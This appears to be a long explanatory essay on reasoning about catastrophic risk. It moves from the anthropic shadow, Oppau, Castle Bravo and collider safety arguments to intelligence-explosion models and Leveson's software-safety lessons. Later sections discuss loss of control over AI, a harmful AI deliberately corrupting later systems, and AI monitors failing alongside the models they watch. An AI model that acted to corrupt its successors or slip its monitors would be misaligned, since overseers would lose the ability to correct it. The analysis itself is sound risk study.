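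The record of past explosions leaves out fears that proved groundless, which makes a new technology look more dangerous than it is. It also leaves out disasters that people averted, which makes the technology look safer than it is, at least if people will take less care next time.

### Catastrophes with no survivors

Steamboat explosions always left someone alive to describe them, even if only a witness on the riverbank. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can kill every observer. The *anthropic shadow* is the set of events that people could never find in their own past, because nobody would have survived to look.

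Their example involves supervolcanoes. In each period there is a 50 percent chance of an eruption, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. A period therefore passes quietly 50 percent of the time, brings an eruption that people survive 5 percent of the time, and ends humanity 45 percent of the time. Survivors never find a fatal period in their past, so the share of periods with an eruption looks to them like about

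0.05 / (0.50 + 0.05) = 1/11.

The true chance is 5.5 times as high.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The survivors also know that they have survived, which would be very unlikely if such deadly eruptions came every other period. Suppose they find one eruption in the last eleven periods and compare two possible values for the true chance of an eruption.

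| Evidence | Probability if the true chance is 1 in 2 | Probability if it is 1 in 11 | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Exactly one eruption, given survival | 39% | 10% | 1 in 2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1 in 11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Among survivors, a record with one eruption is more likely if eruptions are frequent than if they are rare. But survival itself is much stronger evidence that eruptions are rare, and together the two favour the rate that survivors see. Getting one head in eleven coin tosses would also favour a 1 in 11 chance of heads over a fair coin by 72 to 1, so the deadliness of the eruptions doesn't affect the combined result.

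People who defend the shadow often compare it to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. Someone who catches only large fish with it has learned nothing about whether the pond has small ones. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the wide holes are evidence that the pond has no small fish.

He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's volcanoes from a safe distance. She could have discovered a fatal eruption, so she has no reason to distrust the frequency she finds. A human can know the same facts about Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is the human, which has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

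This is persuasive, but Thomas expects controversy over his view that people can reason from ordinary chances without first asking how many observers each outcome would produce. Someone who assumes the universe is so large that observers must exist somewhere may still think that finding themselves on a lucky planet is no evidence of safety.

For most explosions the dispute doesn't matter, since no boiler or powder store could kill everyone. It does affect how much comfort people can take from their species' long survival. Thomas discusses an estimate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, who take humanity to be about 200,000 years old. If natural hazards had a 7 in 100,000 chance of ending it each year, the chance of lasting this long would be

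e^(−0.00007 × 200,000) = e^(−14),

or about one in a million. If Thomas is right, this is good evidence that the natural risk is lower. But people have had nuclear weapons for only 81 of those years, so humanity's age is very little evidence about the risk from technology.

### Twenty thousand safe blasts at Oppau

The chemical company BASF made a fertiliser at Oppau, on the Rhine, from equal parts ammonium nitrate, which can explode, and ammonium sulphate, which can't. The mixture set as hard as rock in storage, so workers broke it up with small explosive charges. According to BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*, tests had seemed to prove that this was safe, and workers had fired more than 20,000 such blasts without trouble. On the morning of 21 September 1921, a blast set off part of the 4,500 tonnes in one silo. The official German count was 559 dead or missing.

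A clean record does put a limit on the danger. If every blast has the same chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of getting through n blasts safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent limit is the value of p at which so clean a record would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For 20,000 blasts the limit is 0.00015, or 1 in about 6,700.

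At a risk of 3/n per blast, another n blasts would cause three disasters on average. A record of n blasts without a disaster therefore can't rule out one in the next n.

The larger problem at Oppau was that the risk had probably changed. Until late 1920 the factory cooled and dried the fertiliser in channels fitted with mixing screws. It then began spraying the hot slurry through a nozzle instead. Hörcher (2016), a BASF employee, explains in *Oppau 1921* that the recipe was still half and half, but the particles were smaller, the material was less dense, and its water content had fallen from 4 to 2 percent. Experiments after the disaster showed that each of these changes made the mixture easier to detonate.

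Spraying also produced a fine dust, which drifted to the edges of the silo and built up in a layer about half a metre deep. Earlier tests had suggested that the mixture could explode only above 55 percent ammonium nitrate. The factory checked the ammonium nitrate content often, but it used average samples, which stayed near 50 percent while the dust at the edges probably went above 55. Hörcher thinks a blast set off this dust, which then set off the ordinary fertiliser near it.

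Kristensen (2016), in *A factual clarification and chemical-technical reassessment of the 1921 Oppau explosion disaster*, calls it a common misconception that the workers had blasted the same material tens of thousands of times. Most of the safe blasts were on fertiliser from the old process. In late May 1921, the factory also began spraying from a nozzle fixed in one position. Counting only the blasts on similar material gives a very different limit on the risk of an explosion.

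| Safe blasts counted | Number | Highest risk per blast that the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All fertiliser at Oppau | 20,000–30,000 | 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Fertiliser sprayed in the silo before the nozzle was fixed | 100–120 | About 1 in 35 to 1 in 40 |
| Fertiliser sprayed from the fixed nozzle | Probably 13 | About 1 in 5 |

The disaster probably came with the first blast on the second day of work on the newest fertiliser. Hörcher calls it the second blasting operation since the introduction of spraying, which conflicts with Kristensen's count of more than a hundred earlier shots. By either count, there was very little experience with the new material.

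Neither man can prove the cause. The German parliament's investigators concluded that nobody could reliably determine it, and the fertiliser most able to explode was gone. But the timing makes the change of process the best explanation.

The managers' mistake is easier to see now than it was then. To avoid it, they would have had to start a new count when the drying changed, but they had no strong reason to think drying mattered, because chemists of the time judged such a mixture mainly by its ingredients. During a short trial in early September, pure ammonium nitrate collected on the silo's walls. Workers carefully scraped it off because they knew it was dangerous, but they left the dust from the mixed fertiliser in place.

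### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

The designers of Castle Bravo, the bomb the United States exploded at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954, had far better theory than the chemists at Oppau, but they still underestimated its yield. It was 15 megatons, equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

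The bomb's fuel was a solid compound of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, and most of the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that hits lithium-6 produces tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium and releases a lot of energy. The designers expected the lithium-7 to do almost nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing more tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions.

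*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classes this as an error in the model rather than in the underlying theory. Known physics allowed the reaction, but the designers had left it out of their calculation. (The paper describes the reaction as the decay of lithium-7, which isn't quite right, since lithium-7 is stable until a neutron hits it.) Its example of an error in theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He worked from the planet's loss of heat, before anybody knew that radioactivity was adding more.

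*If Anyone Builds It* uses the Castle Bravo nuclear test to qualify its praise of Fermi. Fermi understood the atomic pile well enough. The bomb's designers also thought they understood what they were building, but they were wrong.

Kunkle and Ristvet dispute both parts of the popular story, that the yield took everyone by surprise and that it caused the fallout that reached inhabited islands. Eleven days before the test, the designers sent its scientific leaders an upper limit of 15 megatons for safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already told planners to keep aircraft far enough away for an even larger explosion. People who didn't know about the missing reaction had still allowed for an unexpectedly large yield.

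The planners' safety margin for the size of the explosion did not protect the islanders, who needed one for where the fallout would go. About 665 of them received too much radiation, and a crewman on a Japanese fishing boat died. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that fallout would have reached the islands even at the predicted yield, because a later 7-megaton test produced a cloud almost as high and wide. They worked for the laboratory that designed the bomb and for a defence agency, so they had some reason to play down the designers' error, but the cloud comparison is sound evidence.

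### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Some dangers, such as a bomb igniting a planet's atmosphere, have no known past cases to count. During World War II, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. The energy from each fusion could heat more air, and the reaction might spread around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the remark, usually attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, that it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk this.

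Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in LA-602, a 1946 report from what is now Los Alamos National Laboratory. Like the self-heating heap, a patch of burning air spreads only if it makes heat faster than it loses it. Hot electrons in the air radiate energy, most of which escapes because air is transparent.

The physicists deliberately overestimated the energy gains. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that the energy would stay where the reaction released it. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter. They also calculated that a bomb would have to heat a ball of air about 57 metres in radius to keep the reaction going. By a rough calculation, that would take the complete fission of around a thousand tonnes of uranium, compared with the 64 kilograms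 in the Hiroshima bomb.

The method that failed at Castle Bravo required a complete list of the important reactions to predict the bomb's yield. Konopinski and his colleagues needed only an upper limit on how much energy nitrogen could supply, and a reaction they had overlooked would probably have fallen within that limit.

In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, the physicist Hans Bethe recalled that the work had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski and his colleagues were more cautious and called for further work, because their argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". By the time they wrote this, the United States had already exploded several atomic bombs, so the decision to go ahead in 1945 must have rested on earlier versions of the calculation.

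### Colliders, and calculations that may be wrong

Particle colliders smash beams together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about a *strangelet*, a clump of unfamiliar matter that might turn ordinary matter into more of itself.

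For particle colliders, similar collisions had already happened in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it, and many of them had more energy than any collider can reach.

A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move very fast, while one produced by beams that meet head-on could be slow, which would make it more likely to react with the matter around it. Physicists writing in 1999 therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them. The physicists used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk from RHIC below 2 in a billion per year.

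In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom objected that the cosmic-ray argument ignored the anthropic shadow. Even if such disasters were common, all observers would live in places that had escaped them. They corrected for this and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw in a safety argument that had already been used to justify running RHIC for five years. If Thomas is right, the argument never needed the correction. Either way, some very careful people are wrong about whether an important safety argument was sound.

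That supports the main warning from Ord and colleagues. A scientist who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report argues that the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but one in a thousand such arguments is flawed. If the chance of disaster is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

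Calculating a smaller probability would barely change the total in the example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. Replacing one in a billion with that figure still gives a total of one in a million.

A one in a thousand chance of a flaw isn't unreasonable. The strangelet argument takes about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. If people would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and its safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues think nobody had justified such a low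 value. But they don't show that the true value is higher, and a flaw in the safety argument wouldn't by itself mean that the LHC was dangerous.

Several independent arguments for safety are more reliable than one very small probability estimate. In 2008 Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three arguments that black holes made by the LHC would not endanger the Earth. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have stopped and survived any that cosmic rays had made. If that is wrong too, black holes dangerous to the Earth should already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, very dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three would fail together one time in a million. Because the arguments share some physics, the real chance of all three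 failing would be higher.

The LHC's own record adds little evidence that it is safe. It has been colliding protons at high energy since 2010, but by the rule of three, sixteen safe years are consistent with a risk of up to about 19 percent a year. Cosmic rays are much better evidence because they have caused far more such collisions.

### What if the bomb had been easy to make?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. He imagines that Szilard, after thinking of the chain reaction, finds that a bomb needs only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a particular way. Real bombs need fissile material from large factories, which governments can watch. With "easy nukes", anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city. Governments might have had to ban common materials or watch everybody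 closely, and civilisation might not have survived.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks this is mostly luck, since physicists in 1933 couldn't have known how hard a bomb would be to make. Freitas-Groff's widest class held 81 inventions that had looked threatening. If future inventions resemble past ones, the rule of three implies that after 81 harmless draws the risk from the next could still be up to about 3.7 percent. The managers at Oppau similarly assumed that their fertiliser would behave as it had before.

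The argument that anything so easy to set off would already have happened in nature, which resembles Rutherford's argument about atomic energy, is stronger for colliders than for devices with carefully arranged parts. Cosmic rays produce collisions similar to those in colliders. A natural reactor formed at Oklo, but as far as anyone knows, an atomic bomb has never formed naturally.

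## Is AI that improves AI like a nuclear chain reaction?

A natural nuclear chain reaction occurred at Oklo, but there is no comparable record of machines designing ever better machines, so people who expect an intelligence explosion have to argue from how one would work. Their argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in 1965, and Fermi's pile later became a common illustration of it.

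### The argument step by step

Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good thought an intelligence explosion would then "unquestionably" follow.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that human intelligence hasn't exploded because, although each discovery helps people make others, they still make them with much the same brains as ten thousand years ago. An AI could rewrite its own mental machinery, including the parts that do the rewriting. He thought it might therefore make a huge jump in intelligence once it passed some threshold, and he used the nuclear pile to illustrate the effect of passing a threshold.

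Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems can do AI research.
2. Better AI systems do it better.
3. Past some threshold, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.
4. Progress then becomes too fast for people to respond.

The first two premises are already partly true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's staff first wrote their own code, then copied snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that could write and edit entire files. But engineers have designed computers on computers for decades without causing an explosion, so these two premises aren't enough.

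Good skips the third premise when he writes "unquestionably". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that a company could automate all of its AI research and still see progress slow down if ideas became harder to find. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky likewise identified the main question as the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", or how much extra ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve itself.

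### Neutrons don't rebuild the pile

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* argues that self-improving AI differs in nature from a nuclear chain reaction, though people often compare the two. In Fermi's pile, the layout of the uranium, graphite and control rods set k, and the neutrons multiplied without getting any better at splitting uranium. AI research, by contrast, changes the system that does the research, so its growth rate can keep rising.

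The rate can also fall, because researchers tend to make the easy improvements first, whereas one uranium nucleus is as easy to split as the next. Economists have found that industries from farming to computer chips need more and more research to keep improving at the same pace. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to an apple-picking robot that may clear the low branches very quickly but be of little use for the high ones.

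A nuclear chain reaction can also alter its own k. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that engineers can design a reactor so that the reaction slows down when it overheats. In AI research, feedback could speed progress up or slow it down, depending on whether the researchers improve faster than the problems get harder.

### A model with one unknown

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in their Forethought report, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, that the feedback from AI improving AI could be strong enough to accelerate progress. More efficient software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Their argument depends on the *returns to research*, r, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

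A simple version of the model assumes that AI does all the research, that the company gets no new chips, and that research effort rises in proportion to the software's efficiency. If R is all the research done so far and S is the efficiency, then

S ∝ R^r and dR/dt ∝ S.

So each doubling of S takes 2^((1 − r)/r) times as long as the one before. At r = 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research as the last, but the AI researchers now work twice as fast, so both doublings take the same time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

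| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16 months | 22 months | 53 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.4 | 10 months | 8 months | Just under 5 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 1.4, the next ten take eight months, and about five and a half years from the start, the model's equations make efficiency infinite. Real software can't be infinitely efficient, so the model must fail before then.

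The thresholds r = 1 and k = 1 mark different changes. A reaction with k below 1 dies away, while software with r below 1 keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With r at exactly 1, the software doubles at regular intervals, as Fermi's pile did with k *above* 1. With r at 1.4, each doubling is quicker than the last, which never happens in a pile with a fixed k.

The threshold is also much less abrupt than the pile's. The first ten doublings take about eleven years if r is 0.97 and about nine if it is 1.03, so someone living through them might not be able to tell which side of the threshold they were on.

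The model is also limited because it measures efficiency, not intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the process it describes a "labour explosion", since a company ends up with vastly more AI researchers of the same quality. He treats this as a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves smarter.

### How large is r?

If software and research effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of one divided by the growth rate of the other. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort have each tripled every year, which gives

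r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1,

exactly on the threshold. Their figure for effort comes from staff numbers at the leading companies, which grew two- to threefold a year, and from the world's stock of AI chips, which grew about 3.3-fold. The figure for efficiency is one of several that they list. The table below keeps their figure for effort and works out r for each of the others. *Pretraining* is the first and longest stage of training a language model, in which it learns to predict text.

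| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, a 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

Separate estimates of r for image recognition, game-playing systems and language models also span wide ranges on both sides of 1. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether AI research could pass the threshold, even if AI did all of it.

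The first two rows are a particular problem for the model. If new methods help the largest AI models most, part of the past improvement came from having more chips to use them on. A company with a fixed number of chips would then get less from each new method than the historical record suggests. However, Cunningham and colleagues note that researchers may have found methods suited to the largest models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

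Progress can also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use 50 units of computing, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that. The total falls from 100 units to 50.5, so efficiency nearly doubles, but further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 units. An r measured during the spurt would be far too high for the years after it.

### Chips, experiments and waiting

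AI researchers also need chips for experiments. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If a company had a thousand times as many researchers and no new chips, most of them might have to wait to test their ideas. Eth and Davidson reply that better methods have historically reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs, so these obstacles could shrink as the software improves. Nobody yet knows how far extra thinking can replace experiments, and economists who tried to measure this from past prices got inconclusive results.

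Even with plenty of chips, each trip around the loop takes time. Ord calls this the *generation time*, borrowing the term from population growth, disease and nuclear chain reactions. In his example, a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, and the feedback rises in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound has to cross the gap each time.

In the model with r = 1.4, the eighth doubling takes three months. If training each new system also takes at least three months, later doublings can come faster only if each new system brings more than one doubling. Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large the improvement in each generation. He thinks it is very unlikely to shrink that far. Some loops are short, such as an AI rewriting its own instructions in seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements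 quickly unless the underlying model changes too. Other loops, such as inventing a new kind of machine for making chips, take decades.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the closest counterpart to k, a reproduction number for AI research. It divides the boost that a small improvement gives to later research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, the effects of an improvement grow from one generation of AI to the next. Below 1, they fade. Burtsev finds that a company that spends more and more on research can't make these effects double in less than

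τ × ln 2 / ln(reproduction number),

where τ is the time from an improvement until it returns as better research. This is also the formula for the doubling time of a pile, with the reproduction number in place of k. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the limit is about ten months. To go faster, the company has to shorten the cycle or get more out of each improvement.

Burtsev's reproduction number also falls as a line of research approaches its limit. In one of his examples, the difficulty doubles by the halfway point. If the boost from each improvement stays the same, a reproduction number that starts at 2 falls to 1 at that point, and the self-amplifying period ends. A new kind of AI could start another such period.

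A limit is little comfort if nobody knows how high it is. In a fictional dialogue in *If Anyone Builds It*, one character argues that a heap of uranium must be safe because no process can grow forever. The other replies that a bullet's speed is limited too, and a bullet still pierces skin. That reply works equally well against anyone who dismisses an intelligence explosion because software can't become infinitely good, but it doesn't show that the limit for AI research is high.

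### Is AI research feeding on itself yet?

By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the work at the companies that build it. Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging roughly eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. It also compared the decisions that people and its Claude models made in AI research. Models released in 2025 did better than people half the time, and a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, did so 64 percent of the time. OpenAI wrote in July that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. According to an OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

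These figures support the first premise, and the comparison of research decisions supports the second. The figures are weaker evidence for the third, because lines of code are not discoveries and spending is an input to research rather than a result. The figures also come from companies that sell AI. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports industry leaders' claim that the "singularity" has arrived, and defines it as the moment machines begin speeding up their own evolution. That definition sets a low bar, since AI can speed up research without starting self-sustaining growth.

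Cunningham and colleagues set a stricter test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. Two of the authors explain in a note for METR (2026), a research group that tests what AI systems can do, that they want to know whether to expect abilities to grow faster. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Making software about 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. If each extra point raises research effort by a proportion g, progress sustains its own acceleration when

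r × g × 6.5 > 1.

With r at 1, g has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive at all, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

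ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087,

or about 9 percent per point. To reach the threshold, Claude would have had to make them about twelve times as productive. The authors conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but that it seems to be getting stronger.

The figure of 9 percent could easily be too high. It relies on engineers' own estimates that they are four times as productive, which the authors think is very likely an exaggeration. Technical workers in METR's survey reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which gives only 2 to 4 percent per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up every part of research. A 2024 estimate put salaries at about a third of the cost of training leading models. If labour counts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises the total by about 60 percent, or 3 percent per point.

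But 9 percent is an average, and recent gains may have been larger. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine of the sixteen points, the recent rate would have been right at the 15 percent threshold. That threshold also depends on r. If r is 2.1, the highest value in the table, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the survey's 9 percent would be enough.

The index gives some reason to doubt that r is so high. It has been rising by about 14 points a year, and each 2.7-fold improvement adds 6.5 points, so the combined effect of better software and more computing for training has grown about 8.6-fold a year. If software contributed threefold growth, computing contributed nearly threefold, which is plausible. But if software contributed tenfold growth, companies must have been using slightly less computing to train each new leading model. Outsiders can't rule that out entirely,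 because they have had few reliable figures for training since 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate g, by multiplying the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by a measure of how much researchers' ability matters compared with their number. Older studies put that measure at 0.15 to 0.3. With r at 1, g would reach 15 percent only if AI researchers took up at least half of the budget. No company publishes this share. If experiments took up most of the budget, a company could replace all its human researchers and g would still be below 15 percent.

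The paper's conclusion is probably right for the period it covers, because the best-known errors in the survey make AI look more useful than it was. But the loop doesn't need to become many times stronger to reach the threshold, and nobody outside the companies can measure the loop's strength well.

The calculation also assumes a constant supply of chips, but better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. This second loop is already running, and it could make AI progress accelerate even if the research loop alone could not. It is slower because companies have to build data centres and find the electricity for them. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

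Forecasters disagree about how soon this could change. In a pilot survey METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that the combined growth rate of AI's computing and software efficiency would triple by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8 percent. In May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the survey's, since such an AI could exist without tripling the rate of progress.

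### Would anyone see the threshold coming?

Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of 9 percent with 15 percent is something like Fermi's nightly measurements of the unfinished pile. But Fermi could add one layer at a time and measure the result, while AI companies change their models, staff and chips all at once. The most important quantity in the AI calculation also comes from a survey.

Fast progress isn't a reliable sign of passing the threshold either. In Burtsev's basic model, adding researchers or chips makes progress faster without changing the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its AI very quickly while staying below the threshold, or pass it while progress still looks ordinary. Telling the difference requires measuring how much each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, and how much harder that work has become.

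Checking companies one at a time may miss a chain reaction that they sustain together. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. The reproduction number for the pair is then 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, although neither company would exceed 1 alone. Similarly, two pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a reaction can sustain one when pushed together, because neutrons that escape from one piece split nuclei in the other.

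Ord is more pessimistic about measurement. Whether growth would run away completely depends on what happens at levels of ability that no AI has reached, so current measurements can't confirm or rule it out. He recommends tracking generation times as well, and suggests governments might require the leading companies to report them.

### Fast enough to matter without an explosion

The fourth premise, that progress will outrun people's ability to respond, could hold even if the third is false. Suppose r is only 0.7, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but full automation makes research ten times as fast at the start. The first doubling then takes 1.2 months instead of 12, and the software becomes 32 times as efficient within a year. A regulator who needs two years to write a rule would still be too late, even though there is no explosion.

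Passing the threshold also doesn't have to mean losing control. Fermi's reaction stayed manageable as it grew because delayed neutrons lengthened the time between generations. The equivalent for AI would be the months a company needs to train and test a new model, and one aim of AI research is to shorten them.

Ord warns that larger jumps between one model and the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harms caused by moderately powerful AI. They would also widen the gap between the leading company and a rival a few months behind, making a decisive lead more likely. And a single AI with harmful aims could deliberately corrupt every system built after it, a danger that uranium doesn't pose because one neutron can't influence what later neutrons do.

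The acceleration might stay limited to some kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that needs judgement or experience of the world. An AI that greatly improved its own code might then be little better at running a business. But some skills are dangerous even without broader ability, such as breaking into computer systems.

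Paul Christiano, who compared the costs of atomic bombs and firebombing, long expected AI to advance fairly gradually. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". His warning carries some weight because he had never relied on a sudden jump to explain why AI might be dangerous, but one researcher's warning doesn't measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

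## Can AI be made safe the way boilers were?

Christiano was warning about a loss of control that nobody could reverse. Boiler explosions killed thousands of people, but engineers could study each wreck and build the next boiler better. The computer scientist Nancy Leveson argued in 1992 that programmers should learn from that history before repeating it. She published a journal version two years later, and IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* reprinted the full text in 2021.

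### What Leveson saw in steam engines

Leveson wrote when designers had begun putting computers in charge of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical machines. She thought computers were improving faster than people's ability to write dependable software, just as nineteenth-century engines had improved faster than the boilers that fed them, and she advised keeping programs simple. One Canadian program for shutting down a nuclear plant had about 6,000 lines, few enough for engineers to check by formal methods as well as by testing. The British program for the Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and ran on 300 to 400 microprocessors. It also handled the reactor's ordinary controls, although nuclear engineers normally keep these separate from the shutdown system so that one fault can't disable both.

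She also wanted designers to keep mechanical backups. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, left out the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave at least six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the company added hardware safety devices.

Steamboat engineers fitted safety valves and melting plugs before anyone properly understood why boilers burst, and Leveson thought software engineers were making a similar mistake. Her example was *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together about once in 330,000 uses. But if all three share a tenth of their failures, because every team found the same part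 of the problem hard, at least two will fail together about once in 10,000 uses. Experiments had already cast doubt on that independence, yet most computerised systems on commercial aircraft relied on it. Companies that now use one AI model to monitor another have the same problem if similar training makes both models fail in the same cases.

After a boiler explosion, people usually blamed the owner or operator and rarely the engine's designer. Leveson saw the same habit in her own time. At a British chemical plant, the designers had assumed that the operator would shut everything down if the power failed. When it did fail, the computer printed a long list of alarms while the operator watched, wondering what to do. Leveson wanted qualified people in charge of dangerous software, experiments to find out which programming methods prevent accidents, and standards that set goals without prescribing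 a method.

She also saw that computers, unlike steam engines, were starting to control systems capable of destruction on a large scale, so "even a few accidents may be disastrous". Developers train today's AI models on huge amounts of data rather than writing them line by line, as people wrote the programs she discussed, and nobody can check the result as engineers checked those 6,000 lines. Her advice about backups and qualified staff is therefore easier to apply to AI than her advice to keep the program simple.

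### Steamboats in the AI debate

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the modern case for treating AI like earlier technologies. They list steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation among the industries in which companies competed by cutting corners on safety, which they could do because customers and workers couldn't easily judge the danger and bore much of the cost. Companies stopped competing this way once regulators made them bear that cost. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach to work for AI, citing self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious of the four developers they compare, also did best, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. The comparison covers only four companies, in an industry where a crash is easy to trace to the car's developer.

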